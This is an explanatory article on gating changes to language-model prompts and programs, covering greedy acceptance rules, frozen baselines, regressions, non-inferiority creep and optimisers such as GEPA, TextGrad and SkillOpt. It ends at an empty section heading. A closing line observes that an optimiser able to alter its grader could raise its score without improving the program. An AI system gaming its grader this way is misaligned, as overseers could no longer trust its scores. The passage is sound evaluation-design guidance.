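# Fixed baselines and human review as gates for changes to language-model prompts and programs

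## What does it mean to gate a change to a prompt or program?

A large language model takes in text and produces a continuation. Developers who build a product on one usually leave the model unchanged and work on the prompt, which is the text it takes in. A prompt may contain standing instructions, a few worked examples, documents fetched for the request, and finally the user's message. OpenAI's developer guide *Prompt engineering* describes writing prompts as a mix of art and science because model output is non-deterministic, meaning the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

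Most prompts in a product are templates, which have fixed wording and slots that code fills in at run time. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline of model calls, each with its own template. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also includes the tools that the system may use (like a database lookup) and the control logic that determines which call comes next. A *language-model program* is code that calls a language model one or more times, together with its prompts, tools and control logic. When the model works as an agent, taking many steps towards a goal, engineers call everything around it (prompts, tools, memory and control code) the *harness*. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (Dingler, 2026) sketches a customer-support agent with five prompts, one each to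 route the message, answer from retrieved documents, pick a tool, review for safety and summarise.

A line of ordinary code takes effect only when execution reaches it, but a line in a prompt is part of the input on every call, and the output depends on the whole input. Suppose a developer wants shorter replies about delivery dates and adds "answer in under 80 words". The same limit then applies to a customs dispute that takes six steps to explain, and the reply leaves some of them out. If a later prompt summarises that reply for the billing department, the summary will lack those steps too. Rereading the line won't reveal this problem, so someone has to run the program on other inputs and check the results.

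In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the standing instructions of Claude Code, its coding agent, limiting it to 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task needed more, 100 words in a final reply. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had turned up no regressions. But combined with other prompt changes, the line made the agent worse at coding, and the company removed it four days after release. The effect of such a line also depends on the model. OpenAI's *Prompt guidance* for the GPT-6.2 models advises developers to revisit instructions like "be concise" when they migrate, since GPT-6.2 Astra already tends to write concisely.

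### The proposer and the gate

Someone or something writes a changed version of a prompt or program, called the *candidate*. A person or a rule then decides whether it replaces the *incumbent*, the version now in use. The *gate* is the rule or procedure for making that decision. If the gate accepts the candidate, it becomes the new incumbent and the next revision starts from there; otherwise, the incumbent stays.

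Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, divide the loop into a solver that carries out tasks, a proposer that generates candidates, and a gate. Hand editing has the same parts. An engineer thinks of a better wording, tries it on three or four inputs, likes the replies and ships it. The gate is the engineer's impression, based on whichever inputs came to mind. Dingler calls this manual overfitting, meaning that the author tunes the prompt to a few visible cases and has no others to check it on.

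Some changes go live with almost no gate. Dingler describes a May 2025 incident in which one unreviewed change to the instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, put politically charged content into thousands of unrelated conversations. xAI's remedy included mandatory review of prompt changes.

Revisions to a prompt or program can also come from an *optimiser*, which is software that proposes and tests them automatically, often using a second language model to write them. In the general algorithm of Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, the optimiser fills the open slots with new text, scores the resulting program on a batch of tasks, updates its record with that score and repeats the process. When it finishes, it returns the version it rates highest.

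Proposing a change and deciding whether to accept it are separable, which makes gates worth studying on their own. In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) builds a gate that needs only the results of the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks, so it works the same way whether an intern or an optimiser wrote the candidate. ZayxShawn argues that researchers have spent nearly all their effort on better proposers and relied on habit to decide what to accept. A better proposer raises the share of good candidates that reach the gate, but the gate still has to tell them from the bad ones.

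### A support assistant with two pending edits

Suppose a company's support assistant answers customers, looks up their orders and issues refunds. The company has kept 100 past tickets with known, checkable answers, such as a refund posted to a certain order or the correct last day for a return. The assistant solves 70 of them with the current prompt. An engineer rewrites part of the prompt, and the new version solves 74.

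A second proposed edit changes how the assistant responds to bereaved customers, such as a widow who wants to close her late husband's account. The assistant currently greets her as cheerfully as it greets everyone else. With the edit, it would open with a short condolence, drop the exclamation marks and ask for the death certificate a little later. The company can check whether the account was closed, but it has no score for whether the message was kind, mawkish or faintly insulting.

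Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes a similar distinction within a single support conversation. Code can check whether the ticket is resolved, but deciding whether the tone is appropriate takes judgement. Anthropic suggests grading tone with a language model that follows a written rubric, and says that people must calibrate the model. The company in the example has neither the rubric nor the human grades needed for calibration.

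### Scores and the greedy rule

A *metric* is a rule that turns outputs into a number without a fresh human judgement. DSPy's *Metrics*, a documentation page of a software library for building language-model programs, gives a one-line example that converts the stored answer and the program's answer to lower case and returns true if they match. A metric for the refund tickets would work better if it didn't depend on the wording. Anthropic's guide distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome. An agent may say at the end that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

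Averaging the metric over a set of tasks gives a version its score:

$$\hat{s}_D(c)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mu\big(c(x_i),\,m_i\big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of $n$ tasks, $c(x_i)$ is the output of version $c$ on task $x_i$, $m_i$ is the stored answer, and the metric $\mu$ returns 1 for a solved task and 0 otherwise. The current prompt has $\hat{s}_D = 0.70$ and the candidate has 0.74. The hat marks an estimate. The company wants to know $s(c)$, the average score over all the tickets its customers will send, most of which haven't been written yet.

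Even "solved" needs a definition, because output varies from run to run. According to Anthropic's guide, an assistant that succeeds on a ticket in 75% of attempts has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. The second figure may matter more for a customer-facing product. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) combines the two kinds of measure in one score, with four fifths of the weight on the ordinary success rate and one fifth on the rate at which four attempts all succeed. For the 100 tickets, counting each one as solved or unsolved is enough.

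With a score in hand, most systems use the simplest gate there is, the *greedy rule*. Keep the candidate $c'$ if its score is higher than that of the incumbent $c$:

$$\text{accept } c' \iff \hat{s}_D(c') > \hat{s}_D(c)$$

ZayxShawn describes the rule as near-universal. *SAGE* (2026) gives the same rule for SkillOpt, an optimiser that edits agents' written skills. SkillOpt keeps an edit if and only if its score improves on the current one, so a tie leaves the incumbent in place. The rule accepts the 74-ticket candidate and would also have accepted one that solved 71.

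If none of the 100 tickets involves a death, the bereavement edit is unlikely to affect the score. The rule rejects the edit if the score stays at 70, because there is no gain, and accepts it if run-to-run variation raises the score to 71. Either way, the decision doesn't depend on how the assistant writes to a widow. A change like this needs a different gate, *structured human review*, in which people judge the change under a procedure fixed in advance.

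### What the score is compared with, and on which tasks

The incumbent changes whenever a candidate is accepted, so once the company accepts the 74-ticket version, the next candidate has to beat 74. A *frozen baseline* is a reference version that stays the same across many decisions and is run with the same model, tools and metric each time. The company could keep the 70-ticket prompt as its baseline. Comparing a candidate with the incumbent would then measure the effect of the latest edit, while comparing it with the baseline would measure the combined effect of all the edits. *IF-MAP* (Mao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed reference to look for the agent most worth improving in a multi-agent system. It compares many rewrites of each agent's prompt with the unaltered system.

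A total also hides which tickets changed hands. A *regression* is a task or requirement that the old version satisfied and the new one fails. He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, writes the net change in score as

$$\Delta_{\text{score}}=\frac{\text{failures repaired}-\text{correct answers broken}}{\text{number of tasks}}$$

For the support assistant, the right-hand side must equal 4/100. The candidate may have repaired 4 tickets and broken none, or repaired 14 and broken 10. With 30 unsolved tickets available to repair, the extreme case is 30 repaired and 26 broken. The greedy rule does not distinguish between these cases, although the last would fail 26 customers whose tickets were previously solved. An edit can also break tickets unrelated to its purpose. *Trace2Skill* (2026) describes edits that repair the failure they target but break unrelated tasks.

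The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of reference. The 100 tickets used to decide which version wins are the *selection set*, which papers also call a validation set or development set. The proposer also needs tickets, usually failures from which to work out what went wrong; Agrawal and colleagues call theirs a feedback set. To measure its real gain, a company must also hold back an *audit set* of tasks that it never uses to propose or select changes. He keeps these roles separate, with failures for the editor to study, a development split for selection and a test split used for neither. Mao and colleagues also reserve a separate group of tasks for their trial rewrites.

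The separation matters because an engineer who has studied ticket 17 can write a prompt that solves it, if need be by describing its circumstances in the instructions. Success on that ticket is then very little evidence of how the prompt will do on next month's tickets. Selection also introduces bias, since the top-scoring version may owe part of its score to luck on those particular tasks. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) defines the *overstatement* of a gain as the gain measured on the selection set minus the gain on held-out tasks. If the support candidate gained 4 points on the 100 tickets and 1 point on an audit set, the overstatement would be 3 points.

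### Two ways for a gate to be wrong

The true difference between candidate and incumbent over all future tickets is $\Delta = s(c') - s(c)$. The gate can only use an estimate of $\Delta$, so it can accept a harmful change ($\Delta < 0$) or reject a beneficial one ($\Delta > 0$).

Authors define the first mistake differently. ZayxShawn counts any accepted change without a true improvement as a false commit, and calls it harmful if true accuracy falls. Gao and colleagues allow a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and count an update as unacceptable only when $\Delta \le -\varepsilon$. They use this slightly looser standard because showing that a version is not much worse takes less evidence than showing that it is better, so fewer good candidates fail for lack of evidence.

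Suppose the company receives 10,000 tickets a month and the current prompt solves 70% of them. If the candidate's score of 74 was luck and its true rate is 67%, accepting it adds 300 failed tickets a month. If its true rate is 74%, rejecting it leaves 400 failures a month that the company could have avoided. Counting only failed tickets, the two mistakes are similar in size.

The two errors have different consequences. A harmful change that passes becomes part of the current version, so later candidates build on a weakened version and only have to beat that. Gao and colleagues point out that the loss can persist through the following rounds. Some wrong answers also do more harm than a failed support ticket. Dingler recounts that Air Canada's support chatbot invented a refund policy and a tribunal held the airline to it. A wrongly rejected improvement does no new damage, and someone may propose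 it again. But no complaint will reveal the mistake, and a gate that often rejects improvements can keep a product from getting better for months while the company keeps paying for tests.

A stricter threshold makes one mistake less likely and the other more likely. If the company required at least 78 solved tickets, fewer harmful candidates would pass by luck, but a candidate with a true gain of four points would usually fail. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* therefore describes its gate by how often a true gain of a given size passes and how often a true loss does. Statistical tests offer ways to set the threshold, but they involve the same tradeoff.

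The bereavement edit carries the same two risks, though without numbers to calculate. If the new wording is worse, it hurts a few people at a bad moment, and most of them won't write in to say so. If it is better and the company rejects it, the next widow will still get a message with exclamation marks.

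## How do automated optimisers decide which changes to keep?

The greedy rule compares one candidate with one incumbent, but an optimiser may write hundreds of candidates in a run. It has to decide which to test on the whole selection set, which to edit further, and which one to return at the end. Simple optimisers use a single score for all three decisions, while several newer ones use a different rule for each.

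The early optimisers mostly ranked whole instructions. APE has a language model write candidate instructions from worked examples and keeps the ones that score well. OPRO shows the model earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one. ProTeGi has the model criticise a prompt's failures and generates revisions from the criticism. It carries the top few into the next round, a method called beam search. ProTeGi also uses a bandit algorithm, which gives more test runs to the prompts that look promising so far (Zhou and Cheng, 2026, *Explore More, Validate Less*).

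### MIPROv2 and TextGrad

MIPROv2 first builds a pool of candidates. It runs the program on training tasks and saves successful runs as worked examples, and a language model drafts several instructions for each prompt. MIPROv2 then searches this fixed pool for a good combination of instructions and examples. A program with two prompts, ten draft instructions for each and ten sets of examples for each has 10,000 combinations. Scoring them all on the support assistant's 100 tickets would take a million runs.

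Bayesian optimisation avoids most of those runs by building a statistical model of which choices tend to go with high scores. The original MIPRO, designed by Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, starts with every option equally likely. After some trials, it compares how often each option appears in good and in poor combinations, and uses this to draw the next combination. It doesn't accept or reject options along the way, because a low score only makes an option less likely to be drawn again. Each option also appears in many trials, so one lucky score counts for less than it would under the greedy rule.

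TextGrad repeatedly revises a single prompt. Its name comes from neural network training, where a gradient gives the direction in which to adjust each numerical parameter. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the textual version as three requests to a language model: say how the answer should change to get a better evaluation, say how the prompt should change to produce such an answer, and rewrite the prompt with that change. The new prompt can easily be worse than the old one, so TextGrad has an optional check that scores the new prompt on the selection set and restores the old one if the score has fallen.

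Checking the rewrites takes many more runs than generating the feedback. TextGrad originally ran for 12 iterations with three examples in each, according to *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum* (Ding, Hong and colleagues, 2026). For the support assistant, that would mean 36 ticket runs to generate feedback and 1,200 to check the rewrites.

### GEPA

GEPA, the optimiser of Agrawal and colleagues, uses a cheap check to decide which candidates deserve an expensive one. Each iteration has four steps:

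1. GEPA picks a parent from its pool of earlier candidates and chooses one of the parent's prompts to revise, taking the prompts in turn.
2. It runs the parent on a small batch of tasks from the feedback set. A language model reads the record of those runs, including scores and any comments from the evaluator (such as a compiler error), and rewrites the prompt.
3. It runs the new candidate on the same small batch and discards it unless the average score has improved.
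4. If the candidate passes, it joins the pool. GEPA then runs it on every task in the selection set and stores each task's score separately.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the selection set. Until then, a candidate can stay in the pool even if it scores worse than its parent on the full selection set.

The scores on individual tasks determine which candidates GEPA edits further. For each task, it finds the candidates that share the highest score so far. It then removes any candidate that another one *dominates*, meaning that the other is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. GEPA picks the next parent at random from the rest:

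$$P(\text{parent}=c)=\frac{f(c)}{\sum_{c'}f(c')}$$

Here $f(c)$ is the number of tasks on which candidate $c$ has the highest score, alone or tied.

Suppose the support assistant's selection set had only three tickets: a refund, a return deadline and a parcel stuck at customs. The original prompt, A, solves only the refund. A revision, B, solves the refund and the deadline, so it dominates A and becomes the parent. GEPA runs B on three feedback tickets, and B solves one. In the other two, the assistant promises a delivery date without looking up the parcel, so the language model adds an instruction to check the tracking record first. The new candidate, C, solves two of the three feedback tickets and passes the small check.

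GEPA now runs C on the selection set. C solves the customs ticket, but it also starts looking up parcels when customers ask about refunds and return dates, and it fails both of those tickets.

| Candidate | Refund | Deadline | Customs | Average | Tasks with top score | Chance of being next parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | removed (B dominates it) | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 2 | 2/3 |
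| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 1/3 |

The greedy rule would reject C, since its average is half of B's. GEPA keeps C because no other candidate in the pool solves the customs ticket. It doesn't keep A, which has the same average as C, because B solves every ticket that A solves. The next edit has a one in three chance of starting from C, in which case it might limit the tracking lookup to questions about deliveries. If the budget ran out now, GEPA would return B.

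This way of choosing parents depends heavily on individual runs. If C solved the customs ticket by luck, that one run is enough to keep it in the pool. The final choice uses the average, so it is less sensitive to luck on any one task.

Agrawal and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the parent, using the model Qwen3 8B on four benchmarks and keeping the rest of the search the same. Always editing the top-scoring candidate raised the average test score by 6.05 points, beam search with four candidates raised it by 5.11, and GEPA's rule raised it by 12.44. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, always editing the top candidate produced a program that scored 30.44, below the unoptimised program's 36.90. In one search traced in the paper, this method found an improvement early and then used up its budget trying to refine it. The comparison is good evidence against always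 building on the current best candidate, but it doesn't test whether candidates need checking.

### SkillOpt and edits that need company

Many agents read *skills*, documents of instructions for a type of work, such as editing spreadsheets. SkillOpt (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) revises one such document. By default, it runs the agent on 40 training tasks, and a second model studies the failures and successes in separate small groups. That model proposes additions, deletions and replacements, merges the overlapping ones and ranks them. SkillOpt applies only the highest-ranked edits, with a limit per step that falls from four to two. It then scores the new document on the selection set.

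The limit on edits keeps each version close to the last one, since a full rewrite can erase rules that were working. The gate is the strict greedy rule, and the final documents contained only one to four accepted edits. SkillOpt records each rejected edit with the drop in score it caused and shows this record to the proposing model in later steps. *TeleTune* (2026) also feeds rejected edits back to its optimiser so that it won't propose them again.

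Unlike SkillOpt, TextGrad keeps a rewrite that scores the same as the current version, so it would accept the bereavement edit if the score stayed at 70. The optimiser in *From Monolithic to Modular* (Kulin, Zhuravlev and colleagues, 2026) requires an improvement, as SkillOpt does. When several candidates tie for the best score, it takes the one that changes the least text.

A strict gate, which keeps an edit only if it raises the score, can block repairs that take more than one edit. *SkillNEO* (Ma, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a revision that fixes how an agent processes its input but leaves the output incomplete. The score stays level or falls until another edit finishes the repair, so the gate discards the first edit before that can happen.

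Their optimiser therefore keeps the version in use separate from the versions under development. A candidate replaces the version in use only if it scores higher, or if it ties and has better secondary scores. The next edits normally start from the best of the latest candidates, even if all of them score below their parents. On 86 tasks, this raised the average score of GPT-5.4 Mini from 49.1% to 66.4%, and some of the skills it chose in the end had lower-scoring ancestors. The final evaluation used the same tasks as the search, so the gain may be smaller on new tasks.

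### Rewriting whole programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies a similar loop to source code. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores the result, and a database of scored programs supplies the starting points for later changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine does this with a coding agent that modifies its own code. As Ma and colleagues describe it, each modification starts from a version sampled from an archive, so a new agent can be built from one that was not the best at the time.

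An optimiser can also run some checks on code before scoring it. It can reject a program that doesn't compile, whereas almost any text will run as a prompt. Skills can contain scripts as well as instructions, and Ma and colleagues' optimiser checks new scripts and references to files before it runs a task.

### What happens when every change is accepted

Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents*, compared an optimiser with and without its gate. Their agents play BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks such as opening a door or placing one object next to another. One prompt tells a model how to describe the scene and another tells it how to choose an action. In the gated version, a rewrite had to beat the current prompt's average score by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, first on one set of episodes and then on 20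 others that stayed the same throughout the run. In the ungated version, every rewrite replaced the current prompt.

With the gate, the optimiser rarely accepted a change, and the selection score rose steadily, as the rule nearly guarantees. Without it, the optimiser still found good prompts but often failed to keep them. Fernandes and colleagues compared the prompt with the best selection score in each ungated run with the prompt at the end of that run. The final prompt did worse on fresh episodes, especially on PutNext, the hardest task.

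They suggest that part of the problem was the information available to the proposer. It normally has a record of which past changes passed and which failed, but if every change passes, it can't use that record to tell good edits from bad ones. SkillOpt's results fit this explanation. When Yang and colleagues kept the gate but removed the record of rejected edits, scores on three benchmarks fell by 1.6, 4.6 and 2.4 points.

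The game experiment is strong evidence against returning whichever prompt comes last. It is weaker evidence for rejecting every change that doesn't improve the score, because an optimiser could accept every change, record the scores and return the highest-scoring version at the end.

A gate can also be too strict. When Fernandes and colleagues raised the required gain to 0.10, the gate accepted no changes for six of their ten combinations of task and starting prompt. Some agents were already near the maximum, and an agent that succeeds 98% of the time cannot gain even five points. On PutNext, the agent with the more detailed starting prompt began at 8.3% success. With no required margin, a first check on 20 episodes led to 41.7% success on fresh episodes, while a looser first check, on the six episodes that the proposer had studied, led to 77.5%. Each result comes from one optimisation run,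 so the gap may be partly luck. But when successes are rare, a strict first check may reject useful changes before they can show a gain.

### Blocking bad prompts or finding good ones

A selection step can help by stopping a bad rewrite from replacing a good prompt, or by picking the best of several rewrites. Melcer and colleagues separated these effects by varying the number of rewrites the optimiser produced at each step. If there is only one rewrite, the optimiser can only accept or reject it.

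One experiment used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Web of Lies, a set of logic puzzles about who is telling the truth. In 40 runs, every rewrite replaced the prompt without any selection. Further runs used one to five candidate rewrites, with 15 runs for each number, and the best candidate replaced the prompt only if it scored higher on the selection set. Selection among five rewrites beat no selection ($p = 0.0014$), and a difference this large would be very unlikely if selection had no effect. Selection with a single rewrite gave no significant improvement ($p = 0.44$). Accuracy tended to rise with the number of rewrites, though the correlation was fairly weak.

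Melcer and colleagues conclude that, in this setting, the benefit came mainly from finding good prompts. The experiment had enough runs to detect a large effect from blocking, but could have missed a modest one. They had chosen this setting because selection had helped unusually clearly there. In their main comparison, across three datasets and eight versions of the optimiser, selection produced no significant improvement, but each version that used selection had only five runs, so the comparison could easily have missed a real benefit.

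A "good" prompt here is one that scores well. One of the best prompts from these puzzle experiments told the model that the puzzles always have a definite answer. That is false, because the correct answer to some of them is "unknown", but the instruction helped because the model was answering "unknown" far too often.

### Is a full check needed at every step?

Ding and colleagues argue that it isn't. They ran TextGrad with and without its revert rule on six benchmarks, and the average test score was 72.39 with the rule and 72.96 without it. The difference comes from TREC, a question-classification benchmark, where reverting lowered the score from 81.92 to 77.40. On the other five benchmarks, reverting did better on three and worse on two, and its average score was about 0.2 points higher. These results show that the rule didn't help much, but they don't show that it generally does harm.

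They object that reverting keeps sending the search back to the same prompt. They propose sampling from all earlier prompts instead, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, and testing the sampled prompts on a fresh small batch each time. Each prompt's estimated score is a running average, so a prompt that got lucky once has to keep scoring well to stay near the top. The two versions of this method averaged 74.12 and 74.59.

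Ding and colleagues still used the full selection set every four iterations to choose the prompt they reported. This was sensible because scores varied widely during a search. In one TextGrad run, the prompt at iteration 56 scored more than 20 points higher on the selection set than the prompt at iteration 24.

*No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues for checking every step. Its optimiser, GRACE, shows a language model three tasks that the current prompt solved and three that it failed, so that the rewrite fixes errors without losing what works. GRACE then scores the rewrite on the selection set and keeps it only if it beats the current prompt. After five rejections in a row, GRACE has the model shorten the current prompt by merging repeated instructions and replacing narrow rules with general ones. It adopts the shortened prompt without requiring it to score higher than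 the old one.

One example used a prompt for judging whether a statement follows from a passage. The prompt's score rose from 89.3 to 94.6 in three steps, then fell with further additions. A shortened version also scored 94.6, and a later edit to that version raised the score to 96.4.

When Shi and colleagues made GRACE accept every rewrite, the search improved quickly and then repeatedly got stuck at poor solutions. The optimiser still produced the same number of rewrites at each step, so this is fairly direct evidence that blocking rewrites can matter. But the ablation covers only one task, TREC, the benchmark on which TextGrad did much better without reverting.

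The two experiments used different models and settings, so they don't directly contradict each other. Their results may differ because TextGrad with reverting has no way to leave a prompt it can't improve, while GRACE can shorten the prompt and start again from there. GEPA avoids getting stuck by switching to another parent. If this is right, a strict gate works best in an optimiser that has some other way to get unstuck.

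### The cost of checking

Running tasks usually costs far more than writing candidates. In the game experiments, playing the episodes used over 98% of all tokens, the units of text by which providers charge for model calls. One optimisation cycle on PutNext used about 10 million tokens. Melcer and colleagues limited most of their tests of selection to five runs per setting because of the expense. At the prices they list, their experiment on the number of rewrites cost about $7,000.

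GEPA also spends most of its runs on the selection set, using the scores to choose between candidates but not to help the proposer learn. With Qwen3 8B, its total budgets ranged from 1,839 to 7,051 runs per benchmark. Agrawal and colleagues report that it needed only 79 to 737 runs on feedback tasks to reach its best performance.

The small-batch check reduces the number of runs needed. Suppose an optimiser writes 40 candidates for the support assistant and 15 of them pass a check on three tickets. The check takes 240 runs, because each candidate and its parent are run on all three tickets. Scoring the 15 on all 100 tickets takes another 1,500, for a total of 1,740 runs, compared with 4,000 for scoring all 40 in full.

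Three tickets are enough to catch a badly broken rewrite but not to recognise a modest improvement. If the parent solves each ticket with probability 0.7, independently of the others, a rewrite with the same success rate beats it about 33% of the time. A rewrite that solves 74% of tickets does so only slightly more often, about 36% of the time, while one that solves 40% still beats the parent about 12% of the time.

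Zhou and Cheng use only small checks during the search. Their optimiser adds a rewritten prompt to its pool if it beats its parent on three training examples. Once the pool holds 100 prompts, the optimiser scores 20 of them on the full selection set. With 300 examples in that set, this scoring takes 6,000 runs, compared with 9,000 for the 30 full evaluations Zhou and Cheng allowed GEPA. Across five benchmarks, choosing the 20 at random gave an average test score of 21.96 with Llama 3.1 8B and 45.15 with Qwen3.5 9B, against 21.29 and 43.02 for GEPA. Choosing them with a small predictive model did better than random choice in five of the ten comparisons and worse in the other five.

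Checking every candidate in full can still be affordable if there are few of them. GRACE tests at most 80 prompts, while Shi and colleagues allowed the competing optimisers about 300. On TREC, GRACE's model calls cost $2.80, compared with $3.60 to $10.50 for the others, and GRACE had the highest test score.

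## What should a new version be compared with?

Most of these optimisers compare a candidate with its parent or with the current version. *The prompt optimizer*, the manual for a prompt-testing tool in the Drupal website software, describes the same practice. This makes sense for customers, who will get the current version if the candidate fails. But each comparison covers only one step, so a long series of accepted changes can make a program worse.

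### How small losses add up

Not every change is meant to raise the score. Suppose an engineer halves the length of the support assistant's prompt to save money. The shorter prompt doesn't have to solve more tickets, but it shouldn't solve many fewer. Medical researchers face the same problem when a new treatment is cheaper or gentler than the standard one. They set a *non-inferiority margin*, which Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, describes as the largest advantage for the standard treatment that would still be acceptable. With a margin of $\delta$, the gate becomes

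$$\text{accept } c' \iff s(c') \ge s(c)-\delta$$

The company can only estimate these scores, so its test has to rule out a loss larger than $\delta$ with reasonable certainty. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, because a small test can miss a large loss.

If the margin is one point, each accepted change may lose one point against its predecessor. After $K$ changes, the only guarantee is

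$$s(c_K)\ge s(c_0)-K\delta$$

Ten changes could each pass and still together reduce the share of tickets the assistant solves from 70% to 60%, adding 1,000 failures a month if it handles 10,000 tickets. Axelsson gives the medical name for this, *biocreep*. If treatment C is non-inferior to B, and B to A, C may still be worse than A by more than the margin.

The greedy rule has no margin, but luck can also let a slightly worse candidate win. If results were independent across tickets and runs, a candidate with a true rate of 69% would outscore an incumbent with a true rate of 70% on 100 tickets about 41% of the time.

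The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, found a loss of this kind in January 2020. According to the commit message on NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20200131-1848* (2020), they had merged five patches before a regression test showed that the engine had become weaker. After they removed all five, the test showed no loss, and they decided to make their acceptance tests stricter.

Creep also appears in simulations of medical software. The US Food and Drug Administration had proposed letting manufacturers update approved diagnostic programs under a rule agreed in advance. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) tested several such rules in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They measured the share of ill patients that a program detects and the share of healthy patients that it clears. An update was acceptable if it lost no more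 than five points on either measure and gained on at least one.

In one simulation, the manufacturer kept submitting versions that lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating which measure declined. When the rule compared each version with the last approved one, both measures fell from about 79% to 72%. When it compared each version with the original, both stayed near 78%. Feng and colleagues designed the submissions to cause creep, so the result shows how much performance can fall but not how often creep happens.

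### An old baseline can be too easy to beat

Comparing only with a frozen baseline has the opposite fault. Suppose the assistant has improved from solving 70% of tickets to 80% over a year, and a candidate would solve 74%. A gate that uses only the original prompt accepts the candidate because it is four points better, even though it would fail on 600 more tickets a month than the current version.

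Feng and colleagues found this too in another simulation, where the submitted versions improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. Both measures started at about 70%. Comparing submissions only with the original led to about 42 approved updates and a final result of 75%, while comparing them only with the latest approved version led to about three approved updates and a final result of 80%.

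A gate can use both references. If $b$ is the frozen baseline, the condition becomes

$$s(c')\ge \max\{s(c),\,s(b)\}-\delta$$

If the estimates are accurate, the program can't fall more than $\delta$ below the baseline, however many changes pass. It can still lose earlier gains. With a baseline of 70% and a margin of one point, an assistant that has reached 80% could fall to 69% in eleven steps.

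Feng and colleagues' two stricter rules close this gap by comparing each candidate with every version approved so far. In the two simulations above, they ended near 78% and 80%, about as well as the better of the simple rules each time. But improvement is slower under these rules. When every submission was a real and large gain, they averaged between 75% and 76% over the whole run, compared with 77% for the rule that checked only the latest approved version.

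### The rule in IF-MAP

Mao and colleagues use two references when they optimise an agent's prompt. For each proposed edit, a language model writes four versions. The optimiser scores them on an optimisation set, picks the best one, and usually scores it again on a separate validation set. Both sets are part of the selection set as defined here, because both are used to decide which edits to keep.

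Let $o$ be the gain over the last accepted prompt on the optimisation set. On the validation set, the optimiser computes the gain over the original prompt and the gain over the last accepted one, and $v$ is the smaller of the two. With scores from 0 to 1, the published rule simplifies to

$$\text{accept} \iff (o>0 \text{ and } v\ge 0)\ \text{ or }\ (o>-0.005 \text{ and } o+v>0.005)$$

The first condition accepts an edit that does better on the optimisation set and no worse than either reference on the validation set. The second allows a loss on one set if a gain on the other makes up for it. For example, an edit that gains 6 points on the optimisation set and loses 5 on the validation set passes, because the sum of 1 point is above the half-point threshold. The rule puts no fixed limit on the validation loss, but any loss on the optimisation set must be less than half a point.

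This exception gives a lot of weight to the optimisation gain, which is less reliable than the validation result. The gain belongs to the best of four versions, so it probably includes some luck, while only the winner goes on to validation. Still, comparing each edit with the original stops small validation losses from adding up without limit over several edits, because the total loss against the original must always be smaller than the latest edit's gain on the optimisation set.

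Mao and colleagues optimised 20 agents in six systems, one at a time. Four of the agents ended up with average test scores 0.1 to 1.0 points below those of their original prompts. Run-to-run variation may explain some of these losses, but checking a new version against two references doesn't guarantee an improvement on new tasks.

### What has to stay fixed

Keeping a copy of the old prompt isn't enough to freeze a baseline. The score also depends on the conditions of the run:

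| Condition | How a change could affect the support assistant's score |
|---|---|
| Model version | The provider moves the same model name to a newer model |
| Sampling settings | A higher temperature, the setting for randomness in the output, makes replies vary more |
| Output limit | A lower limit cuts off long replies before the last step |
| Tools | The order database starts returning dates in another format |
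| Grader | A revised rule accepts refunds that it used to mark as wrong |
| Tasks | Someone removes ten tickets with disputed answers |
| Machine and time limits | A slow lookup runs out of time and the ticket fails |

The model version is the hardest of these for a company to control. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. DeepSeek changed the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" across ten documented releases in nineteen months. Five of the nine documented a way to request a fixed snapshot. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) lists using a name whose underlying model can change as a recurring fault in code, and recommends requesting a snapshot and recording its identifier with each run.

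A model can change substantially while its name stays the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Even with a snapshot identifier, users rely on the provider's word for what it is serving. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that let outsiders check that the model, standing instructions and safety filters matched the version described in its published evaluation. Hosts can also differ. By default, Microsoft's Azure service runs OpenAI models with content filters that OpenAI's own service doesn't apply.

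Machine limits matter most for agents that run programs. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, keeping the harness the same and changing only computing resources such as memory. The model scored 6 points higher under the most generous resource limits than under the strictest. Some of the gain came from fewer crashes, and the rest came from tasks that the agent could solve only with more memory, for example by installing large software packages.

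Whatever the conditions, the optimiser must not be able to alter the grader, because it could then raise the score without improving the program.

### Why the baseline has to run again

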